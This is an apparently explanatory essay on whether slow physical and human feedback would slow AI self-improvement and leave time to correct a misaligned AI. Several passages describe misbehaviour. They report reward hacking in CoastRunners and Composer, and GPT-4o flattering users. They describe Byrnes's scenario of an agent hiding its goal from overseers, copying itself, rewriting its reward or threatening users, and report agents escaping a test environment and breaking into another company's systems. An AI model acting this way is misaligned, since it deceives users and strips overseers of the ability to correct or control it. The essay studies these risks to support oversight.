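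### How long does a new chip take?

Engineers typically spend one to three years designing a leading AI chip. They decide what it should do, test the design in simulation and work out where to put billions of transistors. A factory then builds the chip on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. It coats the wafer, prints a pattern on it with light, etches the pattern and cleans the surface, and repeats this for each layer. An advanced chip needs around 80 patterned layers and more than a thousand steps in sequence, so a wafer usually spends about three months in the factory. Packaging and testing add several weeks.

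If the finished chip has a serious fault, the designers may have to correct it and wait months again. Making more wafers at once would not bring the first result any sooner. But as with clinical trials, part of the wait is logistical, because wafers spend much of their time queueing for machines. A factory can get a small batch through in perhaps half the usual time by letting it jump the queues, but it cannot do this for every batch.

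In chipmaking, AI helps most with design. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange components on several generations of its AI chips in hours instead of weeks or months, though outside researchers have disputed how much better its layouts are than those of other software. Another Google system, AlphaEvolve, found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for a later Google chip. Engineers could check the change without making the chip, because the rules of digital circuits are well known. Simulation is less reliable for a new material or manufacturing process, so a factory has to make test wafers to find out how many chips work.

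Building a chip factory takes even longer. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began mass production there in late 2024. Data centres can be built much faster. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took 122 days to install 100,000 AI chips in a former factory in Memphis. A new data centre typically takes one to three years to build, and getting enough electricity can take longer.

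Developing new ways to print chips is the slowest part. Researchers began working on extreme ultraviolet lithography in the mid-1980s, and the first phones containing chips made with it went on sale in 2019. A successor might take less time, since AI could solve many design problems faster and companies might spend more from the start. Engineers would still have to build light sources, mirrors and prototypes, find out why they failed and build new ones.

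If each round of factory building takes three years and triples the supply of AI chips, a 100,000-fold increase takes more than 30 years. If each round increases supply tenfold, it takes 15 years. Robots might build factories faster, and existing factories can switch from phone chips to AI chips, so the first increases could come sooner. But if AI software became ten times as efficient every year, its efficiency would increase a thousandfold while the first factory was under construction. Slow growth in chip production would limit overall growth only if software had stalled or could not improve further without more chips.

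### What limits a very capable AI?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, offers a useful way to think about these delays. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks how much each further gain in intelligence would help, as an economist might ask how much an extra pilot would help an air force that is short of planes. He lists five things that could hold the AI back:

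- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond, and one experiment often depends on the last.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In chaotic systems, even a huge increase in computing power lets anyone predict only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** An AI that respects people has to work within laws on clinical trials and can't force anyone to change their habits.
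- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

The argument that real-world time constraints will slow AI self-improvement is mostly about the speed of the outside world and missing data. Amodei says the physical world will limit how fast an AI learns, whether it learns through training or from new information it takes in while working. But he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell experiments that replace animal tests or by helping to improve the clinical trial system.

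He estimates that such an AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal pace. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time if enough of the work can be done in parallel. But he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow one another and not everything works the first time.

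Amodei gives three reasons for expecting large gains from intelligence. First, a small number of scientists make many of the most important discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Second, many discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Third, successful projects often start small, so money is not always the main obstacle. These are good reasons to think human researchers miss a lot, but weaker evidence that an AI would find the same things quickly, because a promising clue is much easier to recognise after someone has shown what it leads to.

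Clinical trials are the most doubtful part of the estimate. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. He notes that mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and he expects very effective drugs to take about a year from start to finish. At that rate, a cure that requires three drugs in succession, each based on the results of the last, would take about three years. If each drug instead needs four years for its final trial and approval, as Insilico plans for rentosertib, the cure would take at least 12 years, even if the earlier work took no time. His forecast therefore depends on drugs that work well enough for short trials, or on regulators and hospitals becoming much faster.

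Others expect far less. Amodei mentions the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias as careful thinkers who take seriously the idea that the need for real-world data, along with social obstacles, might leave even a superhuman AI with little to add. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. His estimate is not a direct rebuttal of Amodei, because it covered the automation of tasks with the AI of the time and left out the possibility of an AI that makes major scientific discoveries. The recent drug figures are more relevant, and they favour the sceptics for now, since AI has shortened discovery while the whole process has become longer. But they come from a system that people run with AI as a tool, and Amodei has in mind an AI that does the work of a biologist itself.

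Amodei's estimate is also about what AI achieves in the world, not how fast AI improves. He expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly even where other limits delay the benefits, much as in Anthropic's scenario of self-improvement.

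## Does learning from people run at human speed?

Learning from people is slow only when the result that matters takes a long time to appear. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggested line of code within seconds, and a company can retrain an AI on millions of such reactions several times a day. But passing an exam, changing a habit or coming to trust an adviser takes months or years. Having more users doesn't shorten that wait, and simulated people aren't yet accurate enough to replace real ones. Laws and professional rules add delays, although governments can change them.

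### Fast and slow feedback

The health agent and language tutor that Silver and Sutton describe would follow one person for months and get feedback at several speeds. A Spanish learner gets an exercise right or wrong within seconds, but the tutor has to wait a week to find out whether the learner still remembers the word, and perhaps six months for the exam. Very roughly, the delays are:

| What the person does | Feedback delay |
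|---|---|
| Accepts a suggested edit | seconds |
| Replies to an answer | minutes |
| Remembers a new word after a week | a week |
| Lowers their resting heart rate through exercise | weeks to months |
| Passes a language exam | months |
| Keeps up a new habit | a year or more |
| Responds to a new law | years |

People usually care most about the slow results. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine several measurements into one reward and adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction. The health agent could then learn from last night's sleep without waiting for next year's check-up. This works if the quick signals predict the slow result. But a learner may be happiest with a tutor that sets easy exercises, and find out only at the exam that they learned too little.

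OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025. It updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said one of the changes was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings arrive in seconds, but the harm from bad advice that sounds supportive may take months to appear.

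### What a billion users can teach

The most popular chatbots now have over a billion users. Suppose a billion people each have one ten-minute conversation a week with a chatbot service. That is about 24 million hours of conversation a day. Someone who talks for four hours a day for 80 years accumulates about 117,000 hours, so the service gathers about 200 lifetimes of conversation a day.

Suppose that one user in a thousand studies for six months for a language exam. If these million learners' start dates are spread evenly, about 5,500 exam results arrive every day. But if the company changes its teaching today, it has to wait six months to see the full effect.

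The company could try a hundred teaching methods at once, with 10,000 learners each. That is enough to detect a difference between pass rates of 60% and 62% for any two methods. As in drug trials, though, each further round takes another six months.

Much of the conversation also contains no useful feedback. A user who asks a chatbot for a cake recipe on Friday and bakes the cake on Saturday may never tell it how the cake turned out.

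### Coding assistants that learn from their users

Coding assistants are well suited to learning from live users because programmers react to suggestions as part of their normal work. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company behind Cursor trains Tab on programmers' reactions.

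In a simplified version of their method, Tab gets a reward of 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if Tab suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Tab therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so at least 25 million came in during that time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. If they used to accept 30 of 100 suggestions, they now accept about 30 of 79. Tab seems to have learned mainly to leave out suggestions that programmers would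 have rejected.

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release a retrained version every five hours. In that time it collects user interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model and checks that the new version is no worse than the old one. In tests on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%.

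These gains are modest, and the figures come from the company that sells the product. They are still good evidence that an AI can learn from people several times a day. But both systems learned to suit their users better, which is different from getting better at AI research.

Longer tasks will slow this kind of learning. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect users to check in only every few hours, or less often, as agents work alone for longer. They think this feedback will be clearer, because the user will be judging finished work. If a task takes two days, a model retrained every five hours goes through about ten versions before the user judges the result.

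Models can also learn the wrong behavior from quick rewards. Composer got no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. None of the measures they report would reveal a problem that takes longer to appear, such as code that other programmers can't understand a year later.

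### Simulated people

Jackson and colleagues note that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. If a program could accurately predict how people respond, an agent could practise on simulated people, as robots practise in a physics simulator, without waiting for real people.

A well-known attempt to simulate individual people began with *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated these measures two weeks later so the researchers could see how consistent their answers were. The researchers gave a language model each person's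 interview and asked it to answer as that person would.

The original study reported an accuracy of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this was a relative figure: the simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants were when they tried to reproduce their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, the results were:

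| Method | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from basic facts such as age and politics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

By the relative measure, the best simulation scores 72.8/79.5, or about 92%, while always choosing the most common answer scores 75%. The best simulation therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is a more informative measure than the 92%.

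The interviews and surveys did not help in the economic games, where the simulated people were too inclined to maximise their earnings. Simulations also exaggerated how much experiments change people's answers, and the extra information removed only about half of this error. An agent that practised on these simulated people might therefore overestimate how well its advice works.

Simulations do worse in less familiar situations. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their "digital twins" in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation. Each twin was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The accuracy score measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 83% accurate.

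The twins scored 74.8%, which was no better than simulations given only basic demographic facts (74.6%). Random answers scored 62.9%. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.20. The twins' estimates of the whole group's average answer were about as accurate as a survey of ten real people.

The two studies used different models, questions and measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Park and colleagues used a newer model, which may explain part of the difference. But their main test covered fairly stable attitudes, and an agent that learns by trial and error needs to know how people will react to something new. Peng and colleagues' test was closer to that.

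Later research also suggests that simulating individuals is difficult. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that models often stay close to the population average, so a low average error doesn't mean a model has captured an individual. Researchers also used *Psych-201*, a benchmark described in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), to show that the post-training that turns a language model into a useful assistant makes it behave less like people.

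Predictions about groups are more useful. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Such predictions could help a company decide which ideas to try first on real users.

These studies mostly test what people answer at one moment, not how they change over months. To check whether a simulated learner forgets Spanish as quickly as a real one, researchers would have to follow real learners for months. They could then use the simulation to test other tutors quickly, as long as the new teaching methods didn't affect people in ways that were absent from the original data.

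### Safety, institutions and habits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that society limits how fast AI can learn and spread. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. A better method changes little until someone turns it into a dependable product, people change how they work, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

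The need for safety slows learning as well as adoption. When mistakes can do serious harm, companies have to expand gradually and learn from each stage, as the makers of self-driving cars did. Much of the knowledge inside organisations is also unwritten, so an AI may have to work there to learn it. If so, an AI can't become an expert hospital manager just by thinking faster, because hospitals decide how many cases it sees and how much freedom it gets.

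Habits and working practices can delay the benefits of even a clearly better technology. Electricity had little effect on factory productivity for nearly forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign their factories and reorganise the work around electric motors.

One reply is that AI spreads more easily than electricity did. People can use a chatbot on a phone they already own, and ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users less than four years after its launch. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current use, but the number of people who have tried AI still doesn't show how much they rely on it.

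A better reply, at least on self-improvement, is that AI companies can use a new model in their own research before anyone else adopts it. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI does not delay the next training run. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right that AI will change the economy slowly, even if AI improves itself very quickly.

Their argument is stronger for skills that AI can learn only inside institutions. An AI can become an excellent programmer without a hospital's cooperation, but it may need it to learn why patients stop taking their tablets. How much this matters depends on how well skills from programming and mathematics transfer to such work.

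### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah sets this kind of delay by rule. In a one-year pilot that ends on 5 October 2027, software from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments that patients apply to their skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how oversight loosens as the number of patients grows:

1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
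2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the software prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review only a weekly sample.

These limits are based on the number of patients rather than on time, so if 20 people signed up each day, the first two stages would take 30 days. Acne creams usually need six to twelve weeks to work, so oversight could loosen before anyone knew whether the treatments had helped. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. But a doctor's agreement is what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, because it comes before the result of the treatment is known.

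The same kind of rule can cause a long delay when there are few patients. Another company, Doctronic, has run a Utah pilot since January 2026 in which AI handles requests to renew prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

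Low demand may be part of the reason. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, or about 257 a month, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If the medicines formed ten groups with equal demand, no group would have reached 250 requests by the end of September, even counting those the AI didn't complete. At the same rate, each group would take more than three years to receive another 1,000 requests. With ten times as many patients, it would take about four months.

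Utah has also chosen to be careful. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists eight steps a company must complete before launch, including a long proposal that outside experts review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors judged Doctronic's AI too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them, and that the office welcomed the caution and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. The state's medical licensing board went further and asked in April for the pilot to be suspended.

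Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, but they relied on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new illness, the doctor might miss it too. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds their condition has changed. The state's evidence on benefits will also take time. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months into the pilot, says the office had left most outcome measures to later phases.

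Utah could shorten these stages at any time, and it has already relaxed some of its usual rules to allow both pilots. Doctronic has also spoken to regulators in Arizona, where approval could bring in more patients and speed up the collection of results. Even with both changes, finding out whether a patient is healthier six months after a renewal would still take six months.

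## Would slower learning leave time to correct a misaligned AI?

Slower learning would help people correct a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as long as they notice the problem faster than the AI improves. It would help less if the harm took as long to appear as the results the AI learns from, and very little if the AI hid the problem or could already do serious damage. AI companies could also add deliberate delays, which have an advantage over natural ones because people can use them to test the AI. So far, Anthropic has committed to only 14 days per model.

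### Adjusting a faulty reward

Silver and Sutton don't expect developers to choose the right reward on the first try. As with their health agent, they want users' satisfaction to determine how much each measurement counts towards the reward. The agent learns to increase the reward, while a higher level of learning adjusts how the reward is calculated.

Suppose a fitness agent gets one point for every thousand steps a user takes and one for every hour of sleep. A day with 30,000 steps and five hours of sleep earns 35 points, while a day with 10,000 steps and eight hours of sleep earns 18, so the agent pushes the user towards exhaustion. The user complains, and the upper level raises the reward for sleep to ten points an hour. The first day would now earn 80 points and the second 90, so the agent changes its advice.

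Silver and Sutton apply the same idea to Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up everything on Earth. They argue that signs of human concern could change the AI's reward long before that happened. People already adjust each other's incentives in this way, for instance when a manager changes a sales target because staff have found a way to cheat. Silver and Sutton admit that this offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment", just as it offers none between people.

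The method works in the fitness example because the user feels tired within days and complains, and the agent accepts the change. If the extra walking damaged the user's knees over a year, the user would have nothing to complain about for most of that year. Silver and Sutton also concede that autonomous agents give people fewer chances to step in. A user has 30 chances a month to object if the agent reports every evening, but only one if it works alone for the month.

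### How many loops before a correction?

Whether people can correct an AI in time depends on how much it improves while they are finding and fixing the fault. A simple way to express this, though not an established measure from the literature, is

loops before correction = (detection time + repair time) / generation time

If people need 60 days to detect and repair a fault, an AI that takes 30 days for each self-improvement loop completes two loops before the correction takes effect. An AI that takes one day completes 60. If each loop makes the AI 10% more capable, the slower AI becomes 21% more capable in that time, and the faster one becomes about 300 times as capable. People would be trying to correct a version of the faster AI that was very different from the one they had examined.

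The difference is smaller if short loops achieve less than long ones. If each one-day loop added only about 0.3%, the AI would again be about 21% more capable after 60 days. But the number of loops would still matter, because each one could pass on the fault. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all of its successors. After 60 loops, developers would have 60 successors to check instead of two.

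The brake argument implies that physical experience lengthens the generation time and so reduces the number of loops. However, it can also lengthen the detection time, because a harm that takes a year to appear also takes a year to detect. Suppose that without any physical delay, a loop takes one day and people need 60 days to detect and repair a fault. A one-year wait then has very different effects depending on who has to wait:

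| Who waits a year for results | Detection and repair | Generation time | Loops before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 days | 1 day | 60 |
| Only the AI | 60 days | 366 days | 0.2 |
| The AI and its overseers | 425 days | 366 days | 1.2 |
| Only the overseers | 425 days | 1 day | 425 |

In Silver and Sutton's drug example, an agent that designs a new drug learns whether it works only when patients' results arrive, and the agent's overseers learn about most of the harm at the same time. The delay still helps a lot, because the agent completes about one loop before the correction instead of 60.

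The slowness of the physical world makes correction harder if it delays the overseers but not the AI. This could easily happen if AI improves mainly through training runs and verifiable rewards, as it does now. For example, an AI could get better every day at writing code that passes its tests, while a habit of writing code that nobody can maintain takes a year to cause trouble.

Overseers can sometimes read an AI's plans before it acts on them and causes harm. Current language models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary words, so people or monitoring programs may be able to spot a bad plan within seconds. But Silver and Sutton expect experiential agents to discover more efficient ways of thinking that don't use human language. If they are right, overseers could lose this early warning just as agents begin to work alone for longer.

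### Does trial and error eventually fail?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that more time for trial and error would not be enough. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AIs will probably be reinforcement learning agents, but thinks their plan for controlling these agents would fail.

He describes how developers currently fix such agents through "the usual agent debugging loop". They train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they turn it off, change the reward or training environment, and try again. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent learned to collect points by driving in circles while its boat was on fire, instead of finishing the race. Its developers could respond by giving points for passing markers along the course.

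Byrnes expects that developers will be able to turn off a misaligned agent and try again for some time, until an agent becomes good enough at planning to treat them as one more obstacle. An agent that expects its developers to shut it down if they discover its goal can behave well while they watch, and meanwhile gather money or copy itself to other computers. Once it has done that, the developers can no longer turn it off and try again.

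Part of the problem is how these agents plan. The reward arrives only after an action, so an agent must judge its plans in advance with a critic, the network that estimates how well things will turn out. The critic learns from past rewards and can be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything the agent has tried. Normally the agent tries the plan, gets a poor reward and corrects the critic. But if the plan is for the agent to escape to another computer or rewrite its own reward function, the correction comes too late. People do something similar to rewriting their reward function when they take naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of opioids, because they don't want to find opioids rewarding.

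Byrnes also doubts that two-level learning would help. User satisfaction is itself a measurement, and an agent can raise it by manipulating or threatening the user. The agent in the fitness example could attach the user's step counter to a paint-shaking machine. Byrnes argues that changing how much each measurement counts is useless if a powerful agent would do something terrible to maximise any combination of them. Silver seems aware of the difficulty. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he suggested giving an AI the overall goal of supporting human well-being and letting it learn from signs of distress, but added that he didn't claim to have the answers.

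The claim that every combination would be dangerous is the least certain part of the argument. Byrnes supports it with examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward function someone writes down, which is persuasive but not a proof. The claim also applies only to very capable agents, because a weak agent can't threaten anybody and may respond to a better reward as its developers hoped.

### What slower learning could still do

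The best answer to Byrnes is that an AI probably won't become good at deception all at once. To escape correction, it needs both a goal that conflicts with its developers' wishes and the skill to hide that goal. If the skill develops gradually, there should be a period when the AI tries to deceive people and fails, and slower learning would make that period longer.

Suppose this period lasts for one generation, and that a thorough audit takes 30 days and has a 50% chance of exposing the deception. If a generation also lasts 30 days, developers have time for only one audit, which has a 50% chance of missing the deception. If it lasts a year, they have time for 12, and the chance that all of them miss it is about 1 in 4,000. This assumes that the audits are independent. If they all use the same method, they may all miss it for the same reason, so developers would have to use some of the extra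 time to invent new tests.

Byrnes expects developers to treat warning signs like any other bug and retrain the AI until the signs disappear. They would then believe they had fixed the problem and carry on, although the AI might only have learned to hide its goal better. This is a serious risk, but it depends on the developers' choices as much as on the AI. A company could keep some of its tests out of training and treat a failed test as a reason to stop and find the cause.

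OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from the restricted environment where it was training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The pause is some evidence against the expectation that developers would simply carry on, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI found and removed the cause or only the symptom.

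A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that developers may have to stop AIs from gaming their rewards before they can build extremely capable ones, in which case commercial incentives would help with safety. Byrnes replied that companies will probably fix obvious lying and cheating in current models without any new ideas, but that he, Silver and Sutton have in mind future systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning. A method that stops an AI from cheating on tests may not prevent it from resisting shutdown.

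How much Byrnes's argument applies depends on how developers build future AI. He thinks that when a current language model seems kind, it usually isn't pretending, because it learned most of its behaviour from human writing. An agent that learns almost everything from its own rewards wouldn't pick up human habits this way. The argument is therefore especially relevant to Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, which wants its agent to learn without human data.

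Even if Byrnes is right, slower learning could still be valuable because it would give researchers more time before dangerous agents exist, though not more time to correct them afterwards. He thinks a solution probably exists but nobody has found it, and that companies can keep making impressive and profitable agents for a long time without it. If researchers need ten more years to find one, they would have it in time if AI becomes dangerous in fifteen years, but not if it becomes dangerous in three.

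### Harm from existing skills

An AI that learns slowly can still act quickly on what it already knows. If it can already find security flaws or write convincing lies, it doesn't need more physical experience to do harm with those skills. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a test broke into another company's systems, and attacks like that can proceed as fast as the software runs.

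Repairs to software can be fast too. A company that controls all copies of an AI can replace them within a day, as Cursor's updates every few hours illustrate. But it can't replace a copy that somebody has stolen, or one that has moved to a computer the company doesn't know about.

Physical delays are more useful against plans that require new physical experience. An AI that wanted to do without people would eventually have to run power stations, mines and chip factories, and it might need years of practice to do so reliably. Developing a new weapon could also take many rounds of tests. These delays would give people time to notice the plan if the practice or tests looked suspicious. But if companies were already paying the AI to run their factories, it would get the same experience without hiding anything.

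### Pressure to deploy widely

Slow feedback also gives companies a reason to release AI agents widely before they know the agents are safe, because having more users produces more results at once, even though each result takes just as long.

Faults do more harm when their effects take longer to appear. Suppose an agent's advice seriously injures one user in a thousand, but only after a year. A year-long trial with 100 users has only about a 10% chance of including an injury, while one with 10,000 users would include about ten. If the company skips the trial and starts with a million users, about a thousand of them will suffer injuries before anyone has reason to suspect the agent.

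Running the trial with 10,000 users first is safer but takes a year. A competitor that skips it gains a year's lead and a hundred times as much experience. If feedback took a day, the same trial would cause almost no delay. Slow experience therefore puts cautious companies at a greater disadvantage, which partly offsets the safety benefit that Silver and Sutton describe. Regulators can remove much of this disadvantage by requiring every company to run trials, as they do for drugs.

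### Waiting periods

If the physical world doesn't slow AI down enough, companies or governments could. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He still opposes a complete stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build AI safely.

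The sequel proposes a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

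A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, which Ord's theorem shows is enough to rule out infinite growth at a finite date. One advantage over the brake that Silver and Sutton describe is that a waiting period also applies to software research, which mostly doesn't have to wait for the physical world. Another is that only the AI's contribution to its successors has to wait, so people can spend the whole period testing the new model. They can also use the model for safety research, since Anthropic's rule covers only research meant to make future models more capable.

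With 60 days to detect and repair a fault, the number of loops before a correction would be:

| Waiting period | If the rest of the loop takes 30 days | If the rest of the loop takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 60 |
| 14 days | 1.4 | 4 |
| 60 days | 0.7 | 1 |
| 90 days | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Even a 14-day wait would make a large difference if loops became very short, but only a small one at the speeds companies have reached so far. The table also shows the best case for the rule, because it assumes that nothing improves during the wait. In practice, a company could keep using its older models for research and make many small improvements, none of which would count as a significantly more capable model. People would still miss any fault that takes longer than the waiting period to appear.

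The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's commitment hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic would lose control after six more generations of self-improving AI. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, so the policy would delay disaster by less than three months. Waits of 90 days would delay it by about a year and a half. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

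The calculation is fair if the extra days only postpone the same outcome, but they are meant to change it. Even two weeks of testing could do that if it exposed a dangerous fault in the first of the six models. Anthropic would also lose the 84 days to a competitor that didn't wait. If its lead were three months, either six generations or a single 90-day wait would use up nearly all of it. This helps explain why Amodei wants the longer period to apply to everyone.

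### Limits on capability

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting how capable AI becomes instead of how quickly companies can reuse it. On 22 November, the company's chief scientist suggested measuring capability by comparing how well companies' models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern AI's intelligence comes from learning to do this.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. If the model always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20. If that probability rises to 1 in 10, its perplexity falls to 10. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, which in this example falls from about 3.0 to 2.3. Companies could agree on certain values as limits, and each could promise not to go below a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well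 enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors how far the company has got.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, set out the wider policy in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but only after a company showed that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is sensible because the detection time could become very long without monitoring. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

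Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees on the purpose, writing that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are still uncertain about alignment. But he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also notes that loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code.

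Leaving out that stage matters most for the kind of AI that Silver and Sutton want to build, which would learn mostly from its own experience. Such an agent might be extremely capable and still predict human writing badly, so a limit on perplexity would hardly restrict it. AlphaZero, for example, became better at chess than any person without learning to predict text. Two models with the same loss could also have very different abilities if one had gone through much more reinforcement learning. Companies could therefore get around the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which would bring their models closer to the kind of agent that worries Byrnes.

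Other measures could help to fill this gap, and Pachocki's proposal allows for them. Agreement among developers may be harder to reach. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it difficult to slow AI down, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on a method. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic's hope of leading the industry towards safer practices by staying ahead, arguing that this also gives other companies a reason to race.

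### Reporting generation times

Ord more modestly proposes requiring leading AI companies to report how long their feedback loops take, particularly in pretraining and in later training with verifiable rewards. These reports would show whether people were running out of time to make corrections, though they wouldn't slow anything down. If people need 60 days to detect and repair a fault, and a company's feedback loop shortens from 90 days to 30, the number of loops before a correction rises from 0.7 to 2. Capability scores alone might not reveal this change, because they can rise faster even when loops don't get shorter.

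Reports would also make other rules easier to enforce, such as the ones Ord mentions: limits on how much capability can increase each month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. To enforce a 60-day wait, a regulator would need to know when a company finished training a model and when it first used that model to help build another. Companies already record most of this information, and reporting it would reveal less about their methods than publishing their experiments would.

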